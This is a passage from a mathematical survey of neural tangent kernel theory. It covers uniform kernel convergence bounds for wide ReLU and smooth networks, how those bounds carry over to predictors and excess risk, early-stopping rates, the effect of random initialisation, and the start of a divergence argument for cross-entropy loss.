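3. Apply Corollary 35 to every pair of net points, each with failure probability $\delta/(2N^2)$, where N is the number of points. Together these failures have probability at most δ/2.
4. For any x and x′, take the nearest net points z and z′. Then
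$$\big|K_t(x,x')-K^{NT}(x,x')\big|\le\big|K_t(x,x')-K^{NT}(z,z')\big|+\big|K^{NT}(z,z')-K^{NT}(x,x')\big| .$$
The first term is of order $r^2m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$ by step 3. By Hölder continuity, the second is of order $r^2\varepsilon^{2^{-L}}=r^2/m$.

The spacing in step 2 looks odd because it is chosen to cancel the Hölder exponent. It is also well below 1/m, so every input lies within the allowed distance of some net point.

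The full theorem is as follows. Train a ReLU network with L ≥ 2 hidden layers and mirrored initialisation by gradient flow on n distinct inputs, and let $B_r$ be the ball of radius r ≥ 1. For every δ between 0 and 1 and every k > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights,

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\ \sup_{x,x'\in B_r}\big|K_t(x,x')-K^{NT}(x,x')\big|\;\le\;C\,r^2\,m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m},$$

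provided that $m\ge r^k$ and that m is larger than some polynomial in n, $\sum_i\|\tilde x_i\|$, $\|y\|$, $1/\lambda_0$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ and k. The input dimension and the depth are fixed.

The condition $m\ge r^k$ lets the ball grow with the network's width, which is useful if the inputs have no fixed bound. For example, Li and colleagues later take $r=m^{1/48}$. The factor $r^2$ then weakens the rate to $m^{-1/24}\sqrt{\ln m}$, but the ball eventually contains nearly all inputs from any distribution with light enough tails.

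For example, with two hidden layers, inputs between −1 and 1, and all constants set to 1, a width of $10^{12}$ gives a spacing of $10^{-48}$, so the net has about $10^{48}$ points and $10^{96}$ pairs. The bound at the random start fails for a given pair with probability about $e^{-m^{1/5}}=e^{-251}\approx10^{-109}$. The failure probability for the drift, $e^{-c\,m^{5/6}}$, is far smaller. By the union bound, the probability of a failure anywhere on the net is therefore at most about $10^{-13}$. At a width of $10^6$, the union bound exceeds 1 and gives no information, because a single pair fails with probability about $10^{-7}$ and there are $10^{48}$ pairs. The union bound falls below 1 at a width of about $5\times10^{11}$.

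The union bound works only because the failure probability at a single pair is very small, which is why Li and colleagues settle for the exponent 1/5 at random initialization.

### How large the bound is

With r = 1 and a constant of 1, the bound is about 1.2 at a million neurons per layer, about half the earlier kernel value $K^{NT}(1,-1)\approx2.371$ for two hidden layers. Reaching 0.1 takes about $10^{22}$ neurons per layer, as it does for the drift at a fixed pair. Extending the result to all inputs adds an error of order 1/m and leaves the rate unchanged, so improving the bound substantially would require a better bound on the drift. The net affects only the minimum width the theorem requires.

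### The exponent is pessimistic

The proof of Proposition 44 gives $\kappa_1$ an exponent of 1/2 because it treats the two parts of the function separately. Both have infinite slope at u = 1, but the infinities cancel:

$$\kappa_1'(u)=\frac1\pi\Big[-\frac{u}{\sqrt{1-u^2}}+(\pi-\arccos u)+\frac{u}{\sqrt{1-u^2}}\Big]=\frac{\pi-\arccos u}{\pi}=\kappa_0(u).$$

The derivative of $\kappa_1$ is $\kappa_0$, which lies between 0 and 1, so $\kappa_1$ is 1-Lipschitz, and so are its repeated compositions. Only $\kappa_0$ is limited to Hölder exponent 1/2, and no term of the kernel composes $\kappa_0$ with itself. $K^{NT}$ is therefore Hölder continuous with exponent 1/2 as a function of the cosine $\bar u$ at every depth.

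We can remove even this square root by working with angles. Let $\theta_r=\arccos u_r$ be the angle between the signals for the two inputs after r layers. Then $\kappa_0(u_r)=1-\theta_r/\pi$, which is a straight line. It remains to check that $\theta_{r+1}$ never changes faster than $\theta_r$. Differentiating $\cos\theta_{r+1}=\kappa_1(\cos\theta_r)$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{r+1}}{d\theta_r}=\frac{\kappa_0(\cos\theta_r)\,\sin\theta_r}{\sin\theta_{r+1}} .$$

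This is at most 1 if $\sin^2\theta_{r+1}$ is at least $\kappa_0(\cos\theta_r)^2\sin^2\theta_r$. Multiplied by π², the difference between these two quantities is

$$g(\theta)=2\pi\theta-\theta^2-\sin^2\theta-(\pi-\theta)\sin2\theta$$

at $\theta=\theta_r$. This function is zero at θ = 0, and its derivative $2(\pi-\theta)(1-\cos2\theta)$ is never negative for angles between 0 and π, so g is never negative either.

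Every factor in the formula for $K^{NT}$ is thus a Lipschitz function of the first angle $\theta_0$. Adding up the slopes shows that the sum in that formula changes by at most

$$(L+1)\Big(1+\frac{L}{2\pi}\Big)$$

per radian, which is about 4 for two hidden layers. Moving an input x by a distance s turns the extended vector $\tilde x=(x,1)$ by an angle of at most s, because $\tilde x$ has length at least 1. On a bounded region, $K^{NT}$ is therefore Lipschitz in the inputs themselves. If an input moves by $10^{-8}$, the sum changes by at most $4\times10^{-8}$, whereas an exponent of 1/4 would allow a change of order 0.01.

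With Hölder exponent 1, a spacing of 1/m is enough, and the logarithm of the net's size shrinks by a factor of $2^L$. In the example with two hidden layers and inputs between −1 and 1, the union bound then holds once the width reaches about $10^8$ instead of $5\times10^{11}$. But the rate stays the same, and neither width matters much because the error bound reaches 0.1 only at $10^{22}$ neurons.

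The loss is larger in high dimensions, because the dimension multiplies the logarithm of the net's size. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the same calculation with three hidden layers and constants of 1 gives a minimum width of about $5\times10^{29}$ for the exponent $2^{-L}$ and $6\times10^{24}$ for exponent 1. The theorem treats dimension and depth as fixed, so its polynomial doesn't show how the required width depends on them.

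### Counting activation patterns

With one hidden layer, the only discontinuous part of the starting kernel is the set of neurons active for both inputs. Lai and colleagues settled this case for one-dimensional inputs.

Two later papers on networks with one hidden layer control this set directly. *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) and *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) both prove that the fraction of neurons active for two inputs converges to its limit uniformly over the inputs. Both note that their result, unlike that of Li and colleagues, does not depend on the Hölder continuity of the kernel.

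They also prove that, for all inputs of length 1 at once, the fraction of neurons whose pre-activation lies within R of zero is close to $2R/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\kappa)$, where κ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. In the 2026 paper, R is at most of order $\eta T/\sqrt m$, the scale on which a single neuron moves in T training steps of size η. Only neurons that start this close to zero can switch on or off during those steps, so the fraction that can switch is of order $\eta T/\sqrt m$ at every input.

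For deep networks, Xu and Zhu (2024), in *Overparametrized Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, count activation patterns, which are lists of the neurons that are active for a given input. A network with L hidden layers of width m has mL hidden neurons and therefore $2^{mL}$ conceivable patterns, but only a tiny fraction of them can occur.

For example, suppose the inputs are two-dimensional and the network has three layers of 100 neurons. Each first-layer neuron's boundary is a straight line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. Within a region the first layer's pattern is fixed, so the inputs to the second layer's neurons are also linear in x. The second layer therefore divides each region into at most 5,051 smaller ones, and the third layer divides each of those into at most 5,051. The three layers together produce at most about $1.3\times10^{11}$ patterns, compared with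 $2^{300}\approx2\times10^{90}$ conceivable ones. In general this bound is of order $m^{dL}$, which is polynomial in the width.

The kernel has no jumps inside a region, since no neuron switches on or off there. The regions depend on the random weights, so we cannot directly take a union bound over them, but standard results on uniform convergence of averages only require the number of regions to be polynomial.

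For the starting kernel of deep ReLU networks, this approach gives an error of order

$$C^L\,m^{-1/6}+\sqrt{\frac{dL\ln m}{m}}$$

if the width is at least of order $d^2e^{L^2}$. The second term has the form we would expect from the count, because the logarithm of $m^{dL}$ is $dL\ln m$. With d = 10, L = 3 and constants of 1, the terms are 0.1 and 0.02 at a width of one million. Here too, covering all inputs is not the main source of error. The bound is much smaller than the 1.2 of Li and colleagues, but it doesn't include any training.

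### Smooth networks

If the activation function is smooth, the finite network's kernel is continuous too, and the net argument becomes simpler. In *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this argument to prove their bound of order $C^L\sqrt{d/m}\,\ln m$ at random initialization for all pairs of inputs on the unit sphere, where $C$ depends only on the activation function. Their Theorem 32 bounds each weight matrix's contribution to the kernel separately.

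Each contribution is again the inner product of the arriving signals, multiplied by a factor that compares the sensitivities. Each layer stretches the distance between the signals from two inputs by at most a constant factor $C$, so $L$ layers stretch it by at most a factor of $C^L$. A net of inputs with spacing $1/\sqrt m$ therefore gives an error of order $C^L/\sqrt m$ between its points. This net has at most $(3\sqrt m)^d$ points, and the union bound over them contributes a factor of $\sqrt{d\ln m}$.

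The sensitivities can change faster because a neuron's weight vector has length about $\sqrt m$. Moving an input by $s$ can change the neuron's own input, and hence the slope of its activation function, by about $\sqrt m\,s$. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a finer net, with spacing $1/m$. At the net points they use the Hanson–Wright inequality, which bounds how far a quadratic expression in independent normal variables deviates from its mean. No net would be fine enough for this argument to cover ReLU, because its slope jumps.

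The theorem holds for ordinary Gaussian initialisation. Zhou and colleagues train networks with a different kind of mirroring, in which the two halves of the last hidden layer are copies of each other but share all the layers below. The gradients with respect to those lower layers then cancel at initialisation, so the initial kernel contains only the last hidden layer's contribution. The same rate applies to this kernel.

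Theorem 32 concerns the random start only, but another of their results extends it to a limited training time. They bound the Hessian for all inputs at once, by order $C^L(R+1)\sqrt{\ln(m/\delta)/m}$ when the weights stay within a distance R of their start. After T steps of size η, gradient descent has moved the weights by at most $2\sqrt{\eta T}$. The kernel drift is at most of the order of the Hessian times this distance, which for ηT ≥ 1 is

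$$C^L\,\eta T\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{m}} .$$

For smooth deep networks trained for a fixed time, the distance between $K_t$ and the limiting kernel therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ for all inputs, up to logarithmic factors.

### Hölder continuity in the weights

Welper (2023), in *Approximation Results for Gradient Descent trained Neural Networks*, also relies on Hölder conditions, but the main one describes how the kernel changes with the weights. Proposition 44 describes how the limiting kernel changes with the inputs.

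The difference arises because Welper's loss is the squared error averaged over the whole sphere instead of a finite training set. The eigenvalues of the kernel then come arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no positive $\lambda_0$ to guarantee exponential decay. Welper instead assumes that the target function is smooth, and has to show that the error stays smooth during training. This requires the difference between two kernels to be small and also to vary slowly with the inputs.

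Welper therefore measures the difference between kernels in a Hölder norm, which combines the difference's largest absolute value with its Hölder constant in both inputs. Let h be the sum over layers of the distance each weight matrix has moved divided by the square root of its width. By Lemma 4.3, the kernel changes by at most order $h^{1-\alpha}$ in the Hölder norm with exponent α, for any α between 0 and 1.

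A simple calculation shows where such an exponent can come from. If a function is never larger than h and its slope is at most 1, then

$$|g(x)-g(y)|\;\le\;\min\big(2h,\|x-y\|\big)\;\le\;(2h)^{1-\alpha}\,\|x-y\|^{\alpha} .$$

Requiring more smoothness in the inputs therefore gives a bound with a smaller power of h. If the weight matrices move by a distance of order 1, h is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so with α = 1/2 the kernel changes by at most order $m^{-1/4}$.

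For the random start, Lemma 4.4 bounds the Hölder norm with exponent 1/2 by order

$$\frac{\sqrt d+\sqrt u}{\sqrt m}$$

for layers of similar width and moderate u, except with a probability of order $e^{-u}+e^{-m}$. This also bounds the largest error over all pairs of inputs, since the Hölder norm includes it. The bound has no factor $\ln m$, because Welper replaces the single net with a sequence of finer and finer nets, a method known as chaining. It approximates each input by its nearest point in each net and bounds the change in the kernel error from one net to the next. The finer nets have more points, but the steps between them are shorter, and the sum over all the nets stays finite.

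Unlike the result of Zhou and colleagues, Welper's covers only the contribution of the second-to-last weight matrix to the kernel, which is the only part Welper uses to reduce the error. Both results require a smooth activation function.

The table compares the rates, leaving out constants and the dependence on depth, dimension and input length.

| Result | Network | Supremum over | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
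| Arora and colleagues | Deep ReLU | No supremum: one fixed pair, random start | $m^{-1/4}$, up to a logarithm |
| Xu and Zhu | Deep ReLU | All pairs, random start | $m^{-1/6}$ |
| Li and colleagues | Deep ReLU | All pairs in a ball, all t ≥ 0 | $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | Deep, smooth activation | All pairs on the unit sphere, random start | $m^{-1/2}\ln m$ |
| Welper | Deep, smooth activation, one weight matrix | All pairs in a bounded region, in a Hölder norm, random start | $m^{-1/2}$ |

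## From a nearby kernel to a nearby predictor, and to error on new data

With mirrored initialisation, the network and the kernel gradient flow both start from zero, and their equations of motion differ only in the kernel. A bound on the difference between the kernels does not by itself bound the difference between the predictions, because training has no time limit and a small difference in the kernel could in principle add up to a large difference in the output.

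### Subtracting the equations of motion

Let ε be the largest difference between $K_t$ and $K^{NT}$ over all times and all inputs in a bounded region, $r_t=f_t(X)-y$ the network's residual, and $u_t=f_t(X)-f^{NTK}_t(X)$ the difference between the two predictors at the training inputs. Subtracting one equation of motion from the other gives

$$\frac{du_t}{dt}=-\frac1n\,K^{NT}(X,X)\,u_t-\frac1n\big(K_t(X,X)-K^{NT}(X,X)\big)\,r_t .$$

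The first term shrinks $u_t$ at a rate of at least $\lambda_0/n$. The second term makes it grow, but only for a while. The matrix in it has operator norm at most nε, and the residual is at most $e^{-\lambda_0t/(2n)}\|y\|$ by the first-exit argument. Since $u_0=0$, solving the resulting inequality gives

$$\|u_t\|\;\le\;\frac{2n}{\lambda_0}\,\varepsilon\,\|y\|\,\Big(e^{-\lambda_0t/(2n)}-e^{-\lambda_0t/n}\Big).$$

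This bound rises from zero to a peak of $n\varepsilon\|y\|/(2\lambda_0)$, then decays because both predictors converge to the labels.

At a new input x there are no labels to bring the predictors back together. Their difference there changes at the rate

$$-\frac1n\big(K_t(x,X)-K^{NT}(x,X)\big)\,r_t-\frac1n\,K^{NT}(x,X)\,u_t ,$$

and since $r_t$ and $u_t$ both decay exponentially, the integral over all times is finite. If M is the largest value of $K^{NT}(x,x)$ in the region, no other kernel value exceeds M, and we get

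$$\sup_{t\ge0}\big|f_t(x)-f^{NTK}_t(x)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\sqrt n\,\|y\|}{\lambda_0}\Big(1+\frac{Mn}{\lambda_0}\Big)\,\varepsilon .$$

With two hidden layers and the earlier inputs 1 and −1, labeled 1 and −1, M = 7 on the interval between the inputs, so predictions there differ by at most 3.5ε. With ten inputs, labels ±1 and $\lambda_0=0.05$, the factor multiplying ε is 560,000.

Much of that factor comes from a crude step that treats $u_t$ as lying entirely in the slowest direction and $K^{NT}(x,X)$ as pointing the same way. The component of $K^{NT}(x,X)$ in that direction can't be very large, because $K^{NT}(x,X)K^{NT}(X,X)^{-1}K^{NT}(X,x)$ is at most $K^{NT}(x,x)$ for any kernel. Using this bound replaces $Mn/\lambda_0$ with its square root, which reduces 560,000 to about 15,000.

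### The result for deep ReLU networks

Li and colleagues leave this step to the earlier argument of Lai and colleagues and state the outcome as Lemma 12. Under the same conditions as the uniform kernel theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\ \sup_{x\in B_r}\big|f_t(x)-f^{NTK}_t(x)\big|\;\le\;C\,r^2\,m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}.$$

This is the same rate as for the kernel, but without the factors of n, ‖y‖ and $1/\lambda_0$ that appear in the derivation. Those factors multiply the error at every width, so increasing the width does not remove them from a bound proportional to $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$. The lemma can still hold as stated, because for a fixed data set the distance the weights move does not grow with width, and so the kernel drift is at most of order $m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\ln m}$. This is smaller than the stated rate by a factor of $m^{-1/12}$, which offsets any polynomial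 in n, ‖y‖ and $1/\lambda_0$ once the network is wide enough.

*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, which imports the uniform kernel theorem, states a weaker bound for the predictor. Its Lemma E.19 gives $C\,m^{-1/24}\sqrt{\ln m}$ for all times and all inputs in a bounded region, again for a network whose output starts at zero. Halving the exponent is another way to absorb the dependence on the data, because if the factor in front of ε is A and $m\ge A^{24}$, then $A\,m^{-1/12}\le m^{-1/24}$. With a constant of 1, this bound falls to 0.1 at about $4\times10^{48}$ neurons per layer, compared with $10^{22}$ for Lemma 12.

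For networks with one hidden layer, Lai and colleagues state that the predictor converges uniformly, but they give no rate. The lemmas in their proof imply one, since they bound the kernel error by order $m^{-a}\ln m$ for any a below 1/4. By the derivation above, the predictor also converges at this rate, with a constant that depends on the data.

### Avoiding the smallest eigenvalue

If training stops at a known time t, the same two equations give a bound without $\lambda_0$. Gradient flow never increases the residual, so $\|r_s\|\le\|y\|$ at all times, and this is at most $\sqrt n$ for labels between −1 and 1. Dropping the exponential decay from the derivation then gives $\|u_t\|\le\varepsilon\sqrt n\,t$ and

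$$\big|f_t(x)-f^{NTK}_t(x)\big|\;\le\;\Big(t+\frac{Mt^2}{2}\Big)\,\varepsilon .$$

The number of examples also no longer appears in the bound. With 1,000 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, labels ±1 and one hidden layer, M = 5 and $\lambda_0$ is of order 1/1,000. At t = 100, the factor multiplying ε is about 25,000 in this bound, compared with about $4.5\times10^9$ in the sharper of the two bounds that use $\lambda_0$.

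*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* builds on this idea for gradient descent with T steps of size η, where ηT corresponds to t. Inserting the kernel drift for smooth networks, which is of order $\eta T/\sqrt m$, into the bound above would give a squared difference of order $(\eta T)^6/m$. Zhou and colleagues get a lower power by going through two intermediate predictors, so that they never have to follow the changing kernel:

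- The network differs from its linear approximation around the starting weights by a squared error of order $(\eta T)^3/m$. This follows from the earlier bounds on the Hessian and on the movement of the weights.
- The linear approximation differs from gradient descent with the fixed starting kernel $K_0$ by order $(\eta T)^4/m$, because the network's residuals, rather than the linear model's own, drive its weights.
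- Gradient descent with $K_0$ differs from gradient descent with the limiting kernel by order $d\,(\eta T)^4/m$. This is the square of $(\eta T)^2$ times the kernel error at the random start, which is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$.

All three bounds omit logarithms and a factor of $C^L$. Together they give the paper's Theorem 3, which bounds the squared difference at order $d(\eta T)^4/m$. The theorem requires $\eta T$ to be at least 1 and at most about $n/\ln n$, so it does not cover networks trained long enough to fit their data completely.

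The growth with training time may come from the bound more than from the networks. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with widths from 64 to 512 on a smooth function of five variables and compared their predictions with those of gradient descent using the limiting kernel. After a short initial phase, the difference shrank during training, and it was smaller for wider networks.

### Does the bound have to be uniform?

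Suppose the labels are $y=f^*(x)+\text{noise}$, where the noise has mean zero. The best possible predictor is then $f^*$, and the excess risk of a predictor f is the mean of $(f(x)-f^*(x))^2$ over new inputs. By the triangle inequality, the square roots of the excess risks of $f_t$ and $f_t^{NTK}$ differ by at most

$$\Big(\mathbb E_x\big(f_t(x)-f^{NTK}_t(x)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

A uniform bound on the predictor immediately controls the error on new data, but it isn't necessary, because only the mean square matters. Li and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that the approximation has to be uniform to carry over to that error.

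A pointwise bound already covers most inputs. Let p be the probability, over the starting weights, that the two predictors differ by more than ε at a fixed input. Averaging over inputs as well, the expected share of inputs where they differ by more than ε is also at most p. What the pointwise bound does not control is the size of the difference on this small share. If it is never larger than B, the expected mean squared difference is at most

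$$\varepsilon^2+B^2p .$$

Corollary 43 of Li and colleagues supplies such a B. With high probability, the trained network's output is at most $C\sqrt m\,\|\tilde x\|$ for every input and every time. The kernel predictor's bound does not depend on m, so B² is of order m on a bounded region, and a pointwise bound is enough if p is much smaller than 1/m. The earlier example of a randomly placed spike is the borderline case.

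For deep ReLU networks, p is far below 1/m. The small movement of the weights is a single event that does not depend on the new input, and the bound on the kernel at a fixed pair fails with probability of about $e^{-m^{1/5}}$ if the constants are set to 1. At a width of ten million, this probability is about $10^{-11}$, so B²p is about $10^{-4}$ times the number of training inputs. The argument therefore needs neither a covering net nor the much larger width that a union bound over the net requires.

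Li and colleagues use this kind of argument in their proof. For inputs outside the growing ball on which their uniform bound holds, they combine the crude bound of order $\sqrt m$ with the tiny probability of drawing such an input.

Two earlier papers, *Regularization Matters* by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) and *A Non-parametric Regression Viewpoint* by Suh, Ko and Huo (2022), derive optimal error rates for wide networks from kernel regression. Lai and colleagues write that Hu and colleagues' claim about optimal rates "secretly utilizes another unproved fact", namely that the kernel converges uniformly. Li and colleagues criticize both papers more mildly, saying that their claims might have gaps because they overlook the difference between pointwise and uniform convergence.

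A proof that goes directly from pointwise convergence to the excess risk is missing a step. The averaging argument supplies that step whenever the pointwise bound fails with probability well below $1/m$ and the output grows no faster than $\sqrt m$, so the criticism is no reason to think that the rates are wrong.

Bounding the worst error over all inputs requires uniform convergence, since convergence on average over inputs is not enough. Li and colleagues prove such a bound for bounded inputs and sufficiently smooth target functions.

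### What early stopping achieves

With the network replaced by kernel regression, the remaining question is how well kernel regression predicts. The answer depends on how smooth $f^*$ is relative to the kernel. Expand the kernel over the distribution of inputs as

$$K^{NT}(x,x')=\sum_{i\ge1}\nu_i\,e_i(x)\,e_i(x'),$$

where the functions $e_i$ are orthonormal and the eigenvalues $\nu_i$ decrease. (These belong to the whole input distribution, unlike $\lambda_0$, which belongs to the training inputs.) Li and colleagues prove that $\nu_i$ is of order $i^{-(d+1)/d}$ for ReLU networks of any fixed depth and a wide range of input distributions. The relative smoothness s is a number for which

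$$f^*=\sum_{i\ge1}a_i\,\nu_i^{s/2}\,e_i\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_{i\ge1}a_i^2<\infty .$$

A larger s means $f^*$ has smaller components along the later, more rapidly varying functions. With s = 0, $f^*$ only has to be square-integrable, and with s = 1 it belongs to the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space). On a sphere, s corresponds to $s(d+1)/2$ square-integrable derivatives, so s = 1 means one derivative for d = 1 and one and a half for d = 2.

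We can roughly estimate when to stop from how fast kernel gradient flow learns each component. It learns the component along $e_i$ at rate $\nu_i$, so by time t it has learned the components with $\nu_i$ above about 1/t.

1. The components it has not yet learned contribute an error of order $t^{-s}$.
2. It has learned about $t^{d/(d+1)}$ components. Noise in the labels gives each of them an error of order 1/n, which adds up to $t^{d/(d+1)}/n$.
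3. Longer training reduces the first error and increases the second. They are equal at $t=n^{(d+1)/(s(d+1)+d)}$, and the excess risk is then of order
$$n^{-\frac{s(d+1)}{s(d+1)+d}} .$$

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network stopped at this time reaches this rate with high probability, if $f^*$ is bounded and $s > 1/(d + 1)$. The rate is minimax-optimal, so no method can guarantee a faster one for all functions of the same relative smoothness.

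For d = 1 and s = 1, the stopping time is $n^{2/3}$ and the excess risk is of order $n^{-2/3}$, as Lai and colleagues had proved for one hidden layer. With 1,000 examples and constants of 1, training stops at t = 100, after the network has learned about ten components, and the excess risk is 0.01. For d = 2 and s = 1, the stopping time is $n^{3/5}$ and the excess risk is of order $n^{-3/5}$, so 1,000 examples give t = 63 and an excess risk of 0.016. Reducing the excess risk tenfold takes about 32 times as many examples for d = 1 and 46 times as many for d = 2.

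In practice s is unknown, and so is the right stopping time. Li and colleagues show that we can choose the stopping time by cross-validation. If inputs and labels are bounded, we get the same rate by saving the network at times 1, Q, Q² and so on up to about n, for any fixed Q > 1, and keeping the version with the smallest error on a separate set of examples. Early stopping also keeps improving as s grows, whereas kernel ridge regression, which penalizes large functions, stops improving beyond a certain smoothness. The papers by Hu and colleagues and by Suh and colleagues use such a penalty.

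The rates of Zhou and colleagues have the same form, $n^{-s/(s+\gamma)}$ up to logarithms, where γ measures how slowly the eigenvalues decay. Setting γ = d/(d + 1) gives the rate above, but their activation functions are smooth and lead to other kernels. The required width follows from their bound on the predictor. The optimal stopping time is $\eta T=n^{1/(s+\gamma)}$, and $d(\eta T)^4/m$ is no larger than the excess risk if

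$$m\;\ge\;d\,n^{\frac{s+4}{s+\gamma}},$$

again up to logarithms and a factor $C^L$. Stochastic gradients need s + 5 in place of s + 4. Without any assumption on the eigenvalues (γ = 1) and with s = 1, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$ and the width is of order $d\,n^{5/2}$, or about 30 million times d for 1,000 examples. The condition $(n^2/\lambda_0)^{15}$ of Li and colleagues gives at least $10^{90}$ neurons for the same number of examples if $\lambda_0$ is at most 1. Most of this improvement comes from smooth activation functions and from a limited training time, which removes $\lambda_0$.

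### Training until the noise is fitted

Training far beyond the stopping time is harmful if the labels are noisy. Lai and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer trained on n evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1. They show that after a time of order $n^2\ln n$, the network is within order $\sqrt{\ln n}/n^2$ of the function that joins neighbouring data points by straight lines. With 1,000 examples, that time is about t = 7 million, compared with t = 100 for early stopping.

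At a fraction a of the way between two neighbouring inputs, the error of such a function due to noise is (1 − a) times the noise at the first input plus a times the noise at the second. If the noise has variance σ², the variance of this error is $\sigma^2\big((1-a)^2+a^2\big)$, which averages to 2σ²/3 over the interval. This average is the noise's contribution to the excess risk, and more data does not reduce it, because adding data only moves the inputs closer together.

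For deeper networks, Li and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. For every ε > 0, the excess risk after unlimited training, averaged over the noise, is at least of order $n^{-\varepsilon}$. It could still go to zero, but only more slowly than any negative power of n.

The dimension d is fixed in these results, but it grows with n in the theorems on benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. Li and colleagues point out this difference, which accounts for the apparent conflict between the two. When d is fixed, new inputs lie closer to training inputs as n grows, and a continuous function that passes through the noisy labels tends to carry the noise into its predictions at the new inputs. In high dimension, nearly all new inputs are far from every training input, so the adjustments that fit the noise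 can have very little effect on the predictions there.

Lai and colleagues offer another explanation for classification experiments. Researchers often stop training when the network classifies every training example correctly, which can happen long before the loss is near zero. If the labels are mostly correct, stopping at that point amounts to unintentional early stopping.

To test this, they trained a network of width 10,000 on 100 points with eight possible labels and replaced each label by a random one with probability 0, 0.3 or 0.6. With clean labels, the network reached perfect training accuracy at very nearly the same time as its best test accuracy. The gap between these times grew with the share of random labels, and the same happened with AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images. This supports their account of when overfitting looks benign, although the uniform convergence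 theorem does not cover AlexNet.

### Starting from a random output

All these rates assume that the network's output starts at zero. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, by Chen, Li and Lin (2024), analyses the effect of ordinary random initialisation.

The predictor result of Chen, Li and Lin has no convergence rate, although the kernel error keeps its rate of $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$. The rate is missing only because they couple the network's initial function to its Gaussian limit using a general theorem that gives no rate.

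If the two starting functions differ by at most h, the derivation at the start of this section has an additional term of at most $h(1+Mn/\lambda_0)$, so a rate for the predictor only requires a rate for h. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) addresses this kind of problem. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) gives an explicit bound on the distance to the limit during training for networks with one hidden layer.

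A random initial function $f_0$ has a more serious effect on the error. Starting from $f_0$ amounts to learning $f^*-f_0$ from zero, and this difference is generally only as smooth as the rougher of $f^*$ and $f_0$.

For wide ReLU networks, $f_0$ is quite rough. On a sphere, its component along $e_i$ has variance of order $i^{-(d+3)/d}$. For $f_0$ to have relative smoothness s, the sum of these variances, each divided by $\nu_i^s$, must be finite. Since $\nu_i$ is of order $i^{-(d+1)/d}$, this holds only for s < 3/(d + 1), which corresponds to just under one and a half derivatives in every dimension. Chen, Li and Lin prove the same threshold for bounded regions.

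Putting s = 3/(d + 1) into the optimal rate gives $n^{-3/(d+3)}$. A wide network with the right stopping time reaches this rate, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, for any $f^*$ at least this smooth. For uniform inputs on a sphere and a smoother $f^*$, Chen, Li and Lin prove that no other stopping time improves this rate, as long as the training time grows with n. If $f^*$ is rougher than $f_0$, the random start does not change the rate.

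The table shows the rates for s = 1 and how many times more data it takes to halve the excess risk.

| Input dimension | Rate from zero output | Data to halve the risk | Rate from random output | Data to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-0.67}$ | 2.8 times | $n^{-0.67}$ | 2.8 times |
| 2 | $n^{-0.60}$ | 3.2 times | $n^{-0.60}$ | 3.2 times |
| 10 | $n^{-0.52}$ | 3.8 times | $n^{-0.23}$ | 20 times |
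| 784 | $n^{-0.50}$ | 4 times | $n^{-0.004}$ | $10^{79}$ times |

So for s = 1, the random start is harmless in one or two dimensions but very harmful at the dimension of MNIST images. In experiments with artificial data in 5 and 10 dimensions, Chen, Li and Lin found that error fell faster with n for networks with mirrored initialisation than for those with ordinary initialisation.

Chen, Li and Lin also estimated the relative smoothness of the labelling functions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and found it was far above 3/(d + 1). According to the theory, networks with ordinary initialisation should therefore perform badly on these data sets. Real networks with ordinary initialisation do well, and they conclude that the theory may not fully explain why neural networks work.

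The conclusion is plausible, but the argument relies on a rate derived for inputs that fill all d dimensions with a density bounded away from zero. Images of digits occupy a tiny part of the 784-dimensional space of pixel values, so the dimension that matters for the rate could be much smaller than 784.

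## When the kernel does not stay close: loss, output scale, depth and step size

The uniform theorem covers networks of fixed depth, with a factor $\sqrt{2/m}$ in every layer, trained by gradient flow on the squared loss. Changing any one of these conditions can move the kernel away from $K^{NT}$, no matter how wide the network is. Weight decay, which the theorem leaves out but most practical training includes, has the same effect.

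### Cross-entropy loss

Networks that sort inputs into classes usually minimise the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the function $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$ turns the output into a probability that x belongs to class one. Let $s_i$ be 1 if training example i belongs to that class and −1 if it does not. The loss is then

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\big(1+e^{-s_if(x_i)}\big).$$

As noted earlier, this loss approaches zero only if the outputs grow without limit, which here means every $s_if(x_i)$.

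Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that a ReLU network of finite width cannot do this while its kernel stays close to $K^{NT}$. Write $u_i=1/(1+e^{s_if_t(x_i)})$ for the probability that the network gives to the wrong class at $x_i$. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}=-\sum_{i,j}s_iu_i\,K_t(x_i,x_j)\,s_ju_j\;\le\;-\lambda_{\min}\big(K_t(X,X)\big)\,\|u\|^2 .$$

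The proof is by contradiction.

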